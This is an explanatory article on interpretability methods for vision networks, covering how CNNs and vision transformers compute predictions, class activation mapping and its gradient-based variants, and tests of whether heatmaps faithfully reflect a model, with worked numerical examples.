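# Scaling and validating interpretability methods for vision networks

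## Vision networks and two ways of explaining them

Interpretability methods for vision networks are ways to explain what a neural network does when it processes an image. Heatmap methods, of which class activation mapping (CAM) is the best known, colour an image according to how much each region contributed to a prediction. Unit-labelling methods, such as network dissection, attach a word or phrase to one internal component, describing what it responds to. Researchers designed CAM and network dissection around 2016 and 2017 for convolutional networks with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Many vision models now have a different design, and the largest have billions of parameters. Whether the older methods still work on them depends a good deal on how each kind of network turns pixels into a prediction.

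### An image in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies small filters across an image and keeps a spatial grid at each layer. GoogLeNet, which set the state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet competition, is a convenient example because *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of every layer.

The input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a 7-by-7 window of weights that slides over the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the window by the weights, adds up the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge gives a large number where the image has such an edge and a small one elsewhere. These numbers, called activations, form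 a 112-by-112 grid known as the filter's feature map, or channel. Interpretability researchers commonly treat each channel of a CNN as one unit, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) do in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

Later layers apply filters to the feature maps below them. Because these filters can combine many channels, they can respond to edges that meet in a corner, then in higher layers to textures, and further up to something like fur or a wheel. Pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. At the end, GoogLeNet has 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the image, but its value depends on a much wider area because the filters are stacked.

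Global average pooling then replaces each feature map with the mean of its 49 activations. This leaves 1,024 numbers, which record how strongly each channel responded but no longer where. A last linear layer computes a score for each of 1,000 classes. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w^c_k \, a_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij},$$

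where the weight $w^c_k$ ties channel $k$ to class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. A softmax function turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that sum to one. Spatial information survives right up to the averaging step, and class activation mapping depends on that.

### The same image in a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced a design that divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels each. A learned linear map converts the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, the patch token. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, since nothing else marks which part of the image the patch came from. It also starts the sequence with an extra learned vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

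The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the ViT-Base model. Each block begins with attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. From every token $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all vectors of length $d$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all tokens and converts the results into weights,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

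and then updates token $i$ with the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. ViT-Base does this in twelve parallel "heads" per block. Next comes a small two-layer network, the MLP, which handles each token on its own and expands its 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units before compressing them again. Each step adds its result to the token and does not overwrite it. After the last block, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone.

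The hidden units of the MLP are the part of a ViT most similar to a CNN's channels, and Zimmermann and colleagues sampled only those layers when they studied ViTs. Each unit has one activation per patch, so a researcher can arrange its 196 activations in a 14-by-14 grid that looks like a feature map. The resemblance is partly misleading, because every layer of a CNN has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhood structure built in, whereas attention is global. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, a ViT has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. After a single block, a patch token can hold information from the far corner of the image, so high activation at the patch over a dog's ear is weaker evidence that the ear caused it than it would be in a CNN.

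Networks also differ in what they compute their prediction from. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) lists a class token for the DINOv2 and DINOv3 transformers and average pooling for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 25 million parameters. The vision part of Qwen2 averages its patch tokens, according to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026). An explanation method that assumes one of these arrangements needs changes to work with another.

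### Where the evidence lies, and what a unit responds to

An attribution method is any procedure that produces a heatmap, an image-sized grid of scores, for a given prediction. The scores indicate where in the image the evidence for that prediction lies. Each heatmap applies to one image and one output, and it does not identify what the evidence is. For example, a heatmap over a dog's head does not show whether the network relied on the ears, the texture of the fur or the collar.

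Unit labelling instead describes what an internal unit responds to, and the description is meant to hold for every image. Researchers usually infer it from the images that activate the unit most strongly, which they either pick from a dataset or synthesise by adjusting pixels to maximise the activation. The label names a concept, which is a visual property that people have a word for, such as an object, a material or a colour. It does not show whether the unit mattered to a particular prediction. Labelling also assumes that a channel's activation corresponds to the presence of some feature in the input, which Zimmermann and colleagues call a common hypothesis. Polysemantic units remain difficult to label because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this problem by replacing units with learned features.

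In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand both where a feature fires in an image and what it means. They note that the two can differ even for a single feature, which may fire in a predictable place but be hard to describe, or be easy to name but hard to locate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier learned the class "dog" from photographs in which nearly every dog stands on a lawn, and it relies on the grass. A user requests a heatmap for the prediction "dog", and the bright region covers the dog. The heatmap is plausible, because it looks right to a person, but it is not faithful, because it misdescribes what the model computes. Editing the picture would expose the error, because the "dog" score would drop sharply if the lawn were painted out but barely change if the dog were. A faithful heatmap would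 highlight the grass, though many viewers would then think the method had failed.

The example also shows why localisation, the degree to which a heatmap falls on the object named by the class, is an ambiguous measure. It compares the heatmap with a person's outline of the dog, so the misleading heatmap scores well. Good localisation is evidence of faithfulness only if there is independent reason to think the model uses the object. Labels can mislead in the same way. If all the images that most activate a unit show dogs on grass, a person could easily label the unit "dog" even if it responds to the grass.

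People's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features from six vision transformers and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68. But DINOv2 had the lowest median score of the six when participants had to click where a feature would fire on a new image. It scored 71, against 86 for a ViT of similar size trained on class labels (50 is chance). Six models are too few to establish a general relation, but this is a clear case of explanations giving people more confidence than their predictions justified. Colin and colleagues use "plausibility" in a narrower sense, for how well a participant's description matches the images that activate the feature.

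### What growth means

The size of a vision network is usually measured in parameters. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), the first ViTs had between 86 million and 632 million, and Google's ViT-22B had reached 22 billion by 2023. No vision network published since appears to be larger. The largest vision backbone of 2025 and 2026 seems to be DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-parameter ViT that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues described in *DINOv3* (2025). *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists a Web-SSL model that is nearly as large, with 6.45 billion. Smaller networks are still heavily used, and *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) covers 18 vision encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Large multimodal models, which pair a vision encoder with a language model, can also contain small encoders. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026),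 even the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL has a vision encoder of only 0.4 billion, while the biggest InternVL3.5 models use one of 5.5 billion. For an explanation method, more parameters mainly mean that each pass through the network takes more compute, and some heatmap methods need thousands of passes per image.

The number of units matters more for labelling, and it does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. DINOv3 has almost a thousand times GoogLeNet's parameters but only 45 times as many units. MoE-ViE, an encoder from Zhang, Dong and colleagues at Meta (*MoE-ViE*, 2026), has about half of DINOv3's parameters but more than twice as many hidden units. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In every block except the first, 32 small MLPs ("experts") replace the single large MLP, and each patch passes through only eight of them. The counts below are calculated from the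 published layer sizes. A unit is a channel in the CNN and an MLP hidden unit in the transformers.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Units | Layer sizes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.8 million | 7,280 | Szegedy and colleagues |
| ViT-Base | 2020 | 86 million | 36,864 | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| ViT-Huge | 2020 | 632 million | 163,840 | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 6.7 billion | 327,680 | Siméoni and colleagues |
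| MoE-ViE-H | 2026 | 3.5 billion (1.06 billion active per patch) | about 850,000 | Zhang and colleagues |

Collecting human judgements for every unit in a large vision network is impractical. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses to assess 767 units. With the same number of responses per unit, DINOv3 would need about 55 million. Sparse autoencoders add more features to assess. Those that Colin and colleagues trained produced 7,680 features from one layer of a ViT-Base-sized model, more than the total number of units in GoogLeNet.

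Larger networks could in principle be easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues began from the idea that a larger network has enough units for each feature to have its own, so fewer units have to represent several features. They also cite evidence that models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, which might mean that these models rely on features people recognise.

Training data has grown as well. The standard ImageNet set holds 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that pretraining used 1.26 billion images for the original ViT and 4.1 billion for DINOv3, counting repeats. DINOv3 is a foundation model, a model pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Its pretraining used no class labels, so it has no "dog" score for a heatmap to explain until someone adds a classifier. The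 heatmap then describes DINOv3 and the classifier together.

Long training can also change what patch tokens represent. Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv3's classification accuracy kept rising during training, but segmentation, which relies on the patch tokens, got worse after about 200,000 steps. The patch tokens had become more similar to the class token and less specific to their own locations. The researchers fixed this by adding a training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. A heatmap over patches makes sense only if each token still describes its own patch, and other large models may not have been trained with this objective.

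New architectures break more basic assumptions. A hidden unit inside one of MoE-ViE's experts has activations only for the patches that the network sends to that expert, so its feature map has gaps. MoE-ViE also has no class token. Some multimodal models have no separate vision network. The one in *More Than Seeing* (2026) passes image patches through a single embedding layer into a language-model-style transformer. These designs have not replaced encoders. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that, across five model sizes, encoder-free models needed about three times the compute to match models with an encoder. But it also reports that vision-only modules in the earliest layers of the main network performed about as well as an encoder, so the "vision network" to be explained may become a group of layers inside a larger model. Even conventional encoders vary considerably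 in how they are trained. Of the 70 configurations that Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 43 had learned from images paired with text, 11 from images alone, and most of the others from reconstructing images or imitating other models.

Finally, the range of concepts is now too broad for any list to cover. Network dissection can give a unit only those labels that human annotators have already drawn on its reference images, a limit that Colin and colleagues also note. This mattered less for networks that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. DINOv3's developers selected its main training set from about 17 billion Instagram images and trained another version on satellite imagery. A unit in such a network may respond to something that no annotator thought to include, and the method will then return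 an approximate label or none.

It is an open question whether heatmaps and unit labels still work with all these kinds of growth. A second question is how to check their output, since a convincing explanation may be false. The third is how much computation interpretability requires and how much accuracy a network may lose when it is made easier to understand.

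## How class activation maps are computed

GoogLeNet computes a class score by averaging each feature map and then taking a weighted sum over channels. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed that taking the weighted sum first produces a heatmap whose average is the class score. They called this heatmap a class activation map.

### Class activation mapping

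The symbols are those of GoogLeNet's score formula, with $Z$ cells per feature map in place of 49. Sums can be taken in any order, so

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the CAM. The class score equals the mean of the grid plus the constant $b_c$, so the map divides the score exactly among the cells. Zhou and colleagues set $b_c$ to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

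To illustrate the calculation, suppose a network has two channels and a 2 by 2 grid, and the class is "dog". One channel responds to floppy ears and has a class weight of 1. The other responds to striped fur, which counts against a dog, so its weight is −0.5.

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = 1\cdot A^1 - 0.5\cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

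The mean of $M$ is (4 + 0 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The network gets the same number by averaging each feature map first and then taking the weighted sum. Both maps have a mean of 1, so the sum is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The ears in the top left raise the "dog" score, the stripes along the bottom lower it, and the top right has no effect.

To display the map, software enlarges it to the size of the image. This step is less exact than the preceding arithmetic because a cell's activation depends on more than the pixels beneath it. The map shows how much each cell contributes to a class's score, not to its probability. A cell that adds 4 to every class's score is bright in every map but doesn't affect the probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. Subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map removes such cells and shows which others favor one class over the other.

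CAM only works if the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer. AlexNet and VGGnet ended in fully connected layers, which give each cell its own weights. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, then retrained the networks on ImageNet. They also removed layers from the end of GoogLeNet so that its last grid had 14 by 14 cells, which gave a finer map.

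"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" reports that rebuilding a network this way lowers accuracy by 1–2% in most cases. GoogLeNet's top-5 error fits that range, rising from 11.3% to 13.2% (a prediction counts as a top-5 error if the right class is not among the five highest scores). Its top-1 error rose more, from 31.9% to 35.0%. AlexNet's top-1 error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%. Another drawback is that the resulting explanation applies to the rebuilt network, not the original.

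### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of the linear layer with gradients, which are available in any differentiable network. The user picks a convolutional layer, normally the last, and runs the image through the network. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the class score $y^c$ (before the softmax) with respect to every activation in that layer, meaning how fast the score would change if that activation changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each channel, uses the averages as weights, and sets negative values in the result to zero:

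$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

In the two-channel example, the score is a quarter of the sum of all cells in $A^1 - 0.5A^2$. The gradient is therefore 0.25 at every cell of the ear channel and −0.125 at every cell of the stripe channel, and the averages are the same numbers. The map before and after the last step is

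$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.25 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand grid is the CAM divided by four. In any network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the Grad-CAM weights equal $w^c_k/Z$, and the factor of $1/Z$ disappears when software rescales the map for display. The right-hand grid omits the evidence against the class, so the stripes look the same as the empty top-right cell. Even after multiplying by four, its mean is 1, twice the actual score.

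Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because, they argue, these probably belong to other classes in the image. Keeping them raised the error in drawing a box around the named object from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to remove them if the aim is to find objects, but it does not show that they were unimportant to the prediction. To see the negative values, they reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging in the same paper. In the example, this gives 0.25 in both bottom cells and zero elsewhere.

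The main practical advantage of Grad-CAM over CAM is that it leaves the network unchanged. The original VGG-16 had a top-1 classification error of 30.38%, compared with 33.40% for the version rebuilt for CAM, and the two methods located objects about equally well. Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than class scores, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to image captions and answers to questions about pictures.

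On a network like VGG-16, though, the map no longer divides the score exactly, because the layers above the chosen one are nonlinear and the gradients describe them only for small changes around the current image. Averaging the gradients also loses information. Suppose a channel raises the score when it is active in the top row and lowers it by the same amount when it is active in the bottom row. Its gradients average to zero, so the channel disappears from the heatmap even if it determined the prediction.

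### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to correct two weaknesses in Grad-CAM. When an image contained several objects of the same class, Grad-CAM often highlighted only some of them, and it often covered only part of a single object. They traced both problems to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients over each feature map. In their illustration, three feature maps of 80 cells respond to an object at 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 at those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so patterns that occupy fewer cells appear fainter in the result.

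Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad \alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the ordinary score $S_c$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Y^c = \exp(S_c)$, and the coefficient is zero where $g$ is zero. The heatmap is then computed as in Grad-CAM. Channels with more total activation get smaller coefficients, which evens out the weights. With activations of 1 in the illustration, the formula gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, up to a common factor.

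The coefficients hardly vary on a real network. Lerma and Lucas computed them for VGG16 in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) and found that $g\sum A$ is usually small compared with 2. Most coefficients lay between 0.48 and 0.53 for one sample image. Over 10,000 images they also clustered around one half, with a few enormous outliers where the denominator came close to zero. If every coefficient is one half, the correction disappears and the weights in the illustration return to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants during differentiation even though they depend on the activations.

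The remaining difference, the removal of negative gradients, seems to account for most of the improvement. Lerma and Lucas darkened each image wherever the heatmap was low and measured the network's probability for the right class. This probability was typically 1.27 times as high with Grad-CAM++ heatmaps as with Grad-CAM, and 1.25 times as high with a version of Grad-CAM that dropped negative gradients. (Those figures use gradients taken after the softmax. With gradients taken before it, they are 1.24 and 1.16.) Lerma and Lucas tested only one network, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same architecture for their main results. Grad-CAM++ is still in use, although Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that it collapses on ViTs with global attention.

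### Other attribution methods

Comparisons of heatmaps usually include several methods that work on the pixels directly. The simplest is the plain gradient, or saliency map, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and keeps the largest absolute value over the three colour channels. The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. A pixel's gradient can differ a lot from its contribution to the score, because the score may stop rising once a feature is strong enough. The gradient is then close to zero even though the prediction depends on the feature.

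Plain gradients also look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that they can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. The method therefore adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting maps. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and they allow that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might accurately show what the network uses.

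Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with the flattening of the score by following the image from a baseline $x'$, such as a black picture, to its actual values $x$. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

These attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so like CAM they fully account for a quantity. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path bring the sum within about 5% of the integral, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). The original claim that no other method satisfies the same axioms has counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies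 within a class of methods. The attributions also depend on the baseline, which users have to choose. With a black baseline, a black ball gets an attribution of zero however much the network relies on it.

Occlusion needs no gradients. The user covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Patch size affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

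*RISE* (2018) hides many regions of the image at once. It draws coarse random masks, enlarges and shifts them, multiplies each by the image, and records the network's output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, ignoring the masks' soft edges, a pixel's value in the resulting map is the mean output over all masks that leave it visible.

LIME also runs the network on altered copies of the image, usually with whole segments switched on or off. It then fits a simple model, such as a linear one with few terms, to the network's outputs near the original image. That model's weights are the attributions, so their accuracy is limited by how well the model fits those outputs.

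### What CAM assumes about a network

CAM needs a layer with a spatial grid. A ViT's patch tokens can be arranged in a grid after the class token is dropped, but Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this arrangement is only for display and does not imply that the network represents space as a grid.

Each location in the final feature map must also describe its own part of the image, but the CAM equation can hold even when this isn't true. In a ViT that averages its final patch tokens and applies one linear layer, the map's mean matches the class score exactly, as it does in GoogLeNet. But attention mixes the tokens, so a cell's high value may come from something elsewhere in the image.

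Wall and colleagues add that each channel should encode a meaningful visual pattern. This matters for reading the map as a sum of ears, stripes and so on, but less for the heatmap itself. If we replaced the two channels in the example with their sum and their difference, neither of which has a clear meaning, and used weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the CAM and Grad-CAM would stay the same. The Grad-CAM++ map could change, because Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients channel by channel. Grad-CAM does require each channel to affect the class score in roughly the same way at every location, because otherwise the average gradient misrepresents the channel's effect.

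Finally, the score should be close to linear in the feature maps, which Nishankar and colleagues identify as the assumption behind the whole CAM family. Where the score is exactly linear, different methods agree. In the example, setting the top-left activations to zero lowers the score by 1, which is the CAM value of 4 divided by the four cells, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero activations give the same answer. Nonlinear layers break this agreement. Suppose a network scores "dog" by the largest activation in the grid, and a photograph of two dogs makes two cells equally active. Covering either dog leaves the score unchanged but covering both removes it, and a heatmap with one number per cell cannot record both facts.

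## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

Different attribution methods often give different heatmaps for the same prediction, and researchers have no ground truth to show which one is right. They can inspect every weight and activation in a network, but these values don't directly show which image regions mattered. A person's outline of the object can't serve as ground truth, because the network may rely on the background. The right answer can also be ambiguous, for example when a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough to keep the class score high.

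Researchers test for properties that a faithful heatmap should have. For instance, it should change when the network changes, and covering the regions it marks as important should lower the network's score. Each test passes some uninformative heatmaps or penalises some good ones.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a test based on the minimal requirement that a heatmap explaining a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network learned. A researcher computes a heatmap, replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. The researcher then randomises the next layer down, and continues until no trained weights remain. At each stage, the researcher compares the new heatmap with the original, using measures such as the rank correlation between pixel values or the structural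 similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps patch by patch.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages, and repeated the test on small networks trained on digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as more layers became random. Guided backpropagation hardly changed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which gives crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed the test. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures very similar to those from the two failed methods.

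Whether integrated gradients passed depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages, and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected this. With the plus and minus signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies a gradient term by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image stays visible even when the gradient is meaningless. Grad-CAM passed, but not on every measure, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed as high as those of the two methods that failed.

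In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the training set, though their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, much as it would for a network trained on the correct labels.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain these failures. A standard digit image contains one digit on an empty background. A heatmap for a random network may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and the correct heatmap for the trained network also highlights it. The similarity between the two heatmaps therefore doesn't show whether the method reflects the model.

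Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, they paired an image from one group of five ImageNet classes with an image from another group, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the first. When an espresso appeared next to a second object, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but highlighted both objects in a random one. The evidence consists of example maps, and the network was only 77% accurate. Still, it shows that a method can fail this comparison on ordinary images even if its heatmaps do depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld add that their test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both passed.

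In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a case where two tests ranked heatmap methods in opposite orders. When they replaced patches of an image with blurred copies and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation matched the network's behaviour better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did. The randomisation test had ranked it below both. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer, also beat the gradient methods in the blurring test.

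They traced part of the conflict to SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the same patch in heatmaps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an almost perfect result on the test. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

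The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of those layers, it can't affect the layers above, so a faithful heatmap should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards and found that LRP still scored a lake surface and grass as irrelevant. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, add to the problem. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals, so the network had changed less than the test assumes.

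*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). The first, Smooth MPRT, averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of the image before each comparison and randomises layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse once averaging removed their noise, but the largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

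The second, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network at once and measures the relative rise in the heatmap's complexity:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the heatmaps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of their values. A rise from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. A method that returns noise for every network scores about zero, which removes the advantage it had under SSIM. But a histogram ignores position. If randomisation moved the bright region from the dog to the sky and left the spread of values unchanged, $q$ would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

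The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer, working from the deepest layer to the shallowest. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) instead pairs Efficient MPRT with a check that keeps the weights fixed and changes the class. It compares the heatmaps for the two classes using SSIM, so noisy heatmaps can do well on this check too. A heatmap that changes whenever the weights change can still be wrong every time.

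### Removing pixels

Removal tests measure something closer to what most users want to know. A deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the highest heatmap values, and tracks the predicted probability. A steep early fall suggests that the heatmap highlights what the network relies on. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly if the heatmap is accurate.

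A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve, which Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, define for $L$ removal steps as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

averaged over all images, where $f(x^{(k)})$ is the probability after $k$ steps. Suppose a network relies on grass to recognise dogs and starts at 0.9. A heatmap that ranks the grass first, then the dog, then the sky gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an AOPC of (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.525. One that ranks the dog first and the grass last gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and an AOPC of 0.275.

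The main objection is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the image has become strange, whether or not the removed pixels held evidence. Tomsett and colleagues filled the holes with the dataset's average colour and with random colours, and found that such choices can significantly alter the measured fidelity. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep the images more natural, but these can still show colour and rough shape.

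In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test, ROAR (remove and retrain). It computes a heatmap for every training image, removes the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information needed for the task. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar to it.

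However, the new network may use different evidence from the old one. If the original relied on grass and a correct heatmap marks the grass for removal, the new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves. Accuracy then barely falls, which makes the correct heatmap look poor. The new network can also learn to recognise a dog from the shape of the hole left by removing it. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because it requires repeated training and scores a method as a whole, whereas they wanted to assess individual heatmaps.

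Faithfulness correlation avoids retraining by removing many random sets of pixels from a single image. For each set $S$, it compares the sum of the heatmap values with the fall in the network's output:

$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big),$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the heatmap value of pixel $i$ and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the pixels in $S$. An earlier measure removes one pixel at a time. A correlation near 1 means that the heatmap predicts how much each removal matters.

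This works only if removing pixels changes the model's output. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) evaluated 14 methods on ten architectures in *HiLRP*, which extends LRP to newer transformer designs. Faithfulness correlation was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method on which they could compute it. They attribute this to the robustness of modern ViTs, whose predictions often survive the masking of important regions. If the output hardly changes whichever pixels are removed, even a good heatmap has almost nothing to correlate with.

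*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reported that existing measures do not reliably distinguish advanced methods from random heatmaps. It proposed an alternative for ViTs, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), which sorts pixels into groups by heatmap value and compares the groups in pairs. Each pair adds the difference between the groups' total heatmap values to the score if removing the group with the higher total has the larger effect, and subtracts it otherwise. The coefficient is this score divided by the sum of all the differences, and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose three groups have total heatmap values of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05 respectively. The first and second groups are in the wrong order, so that pair contributes −3. The other two pairs are in the right order and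 contribute +5 and +2, so the coefficient is 4/10 = 0.4.

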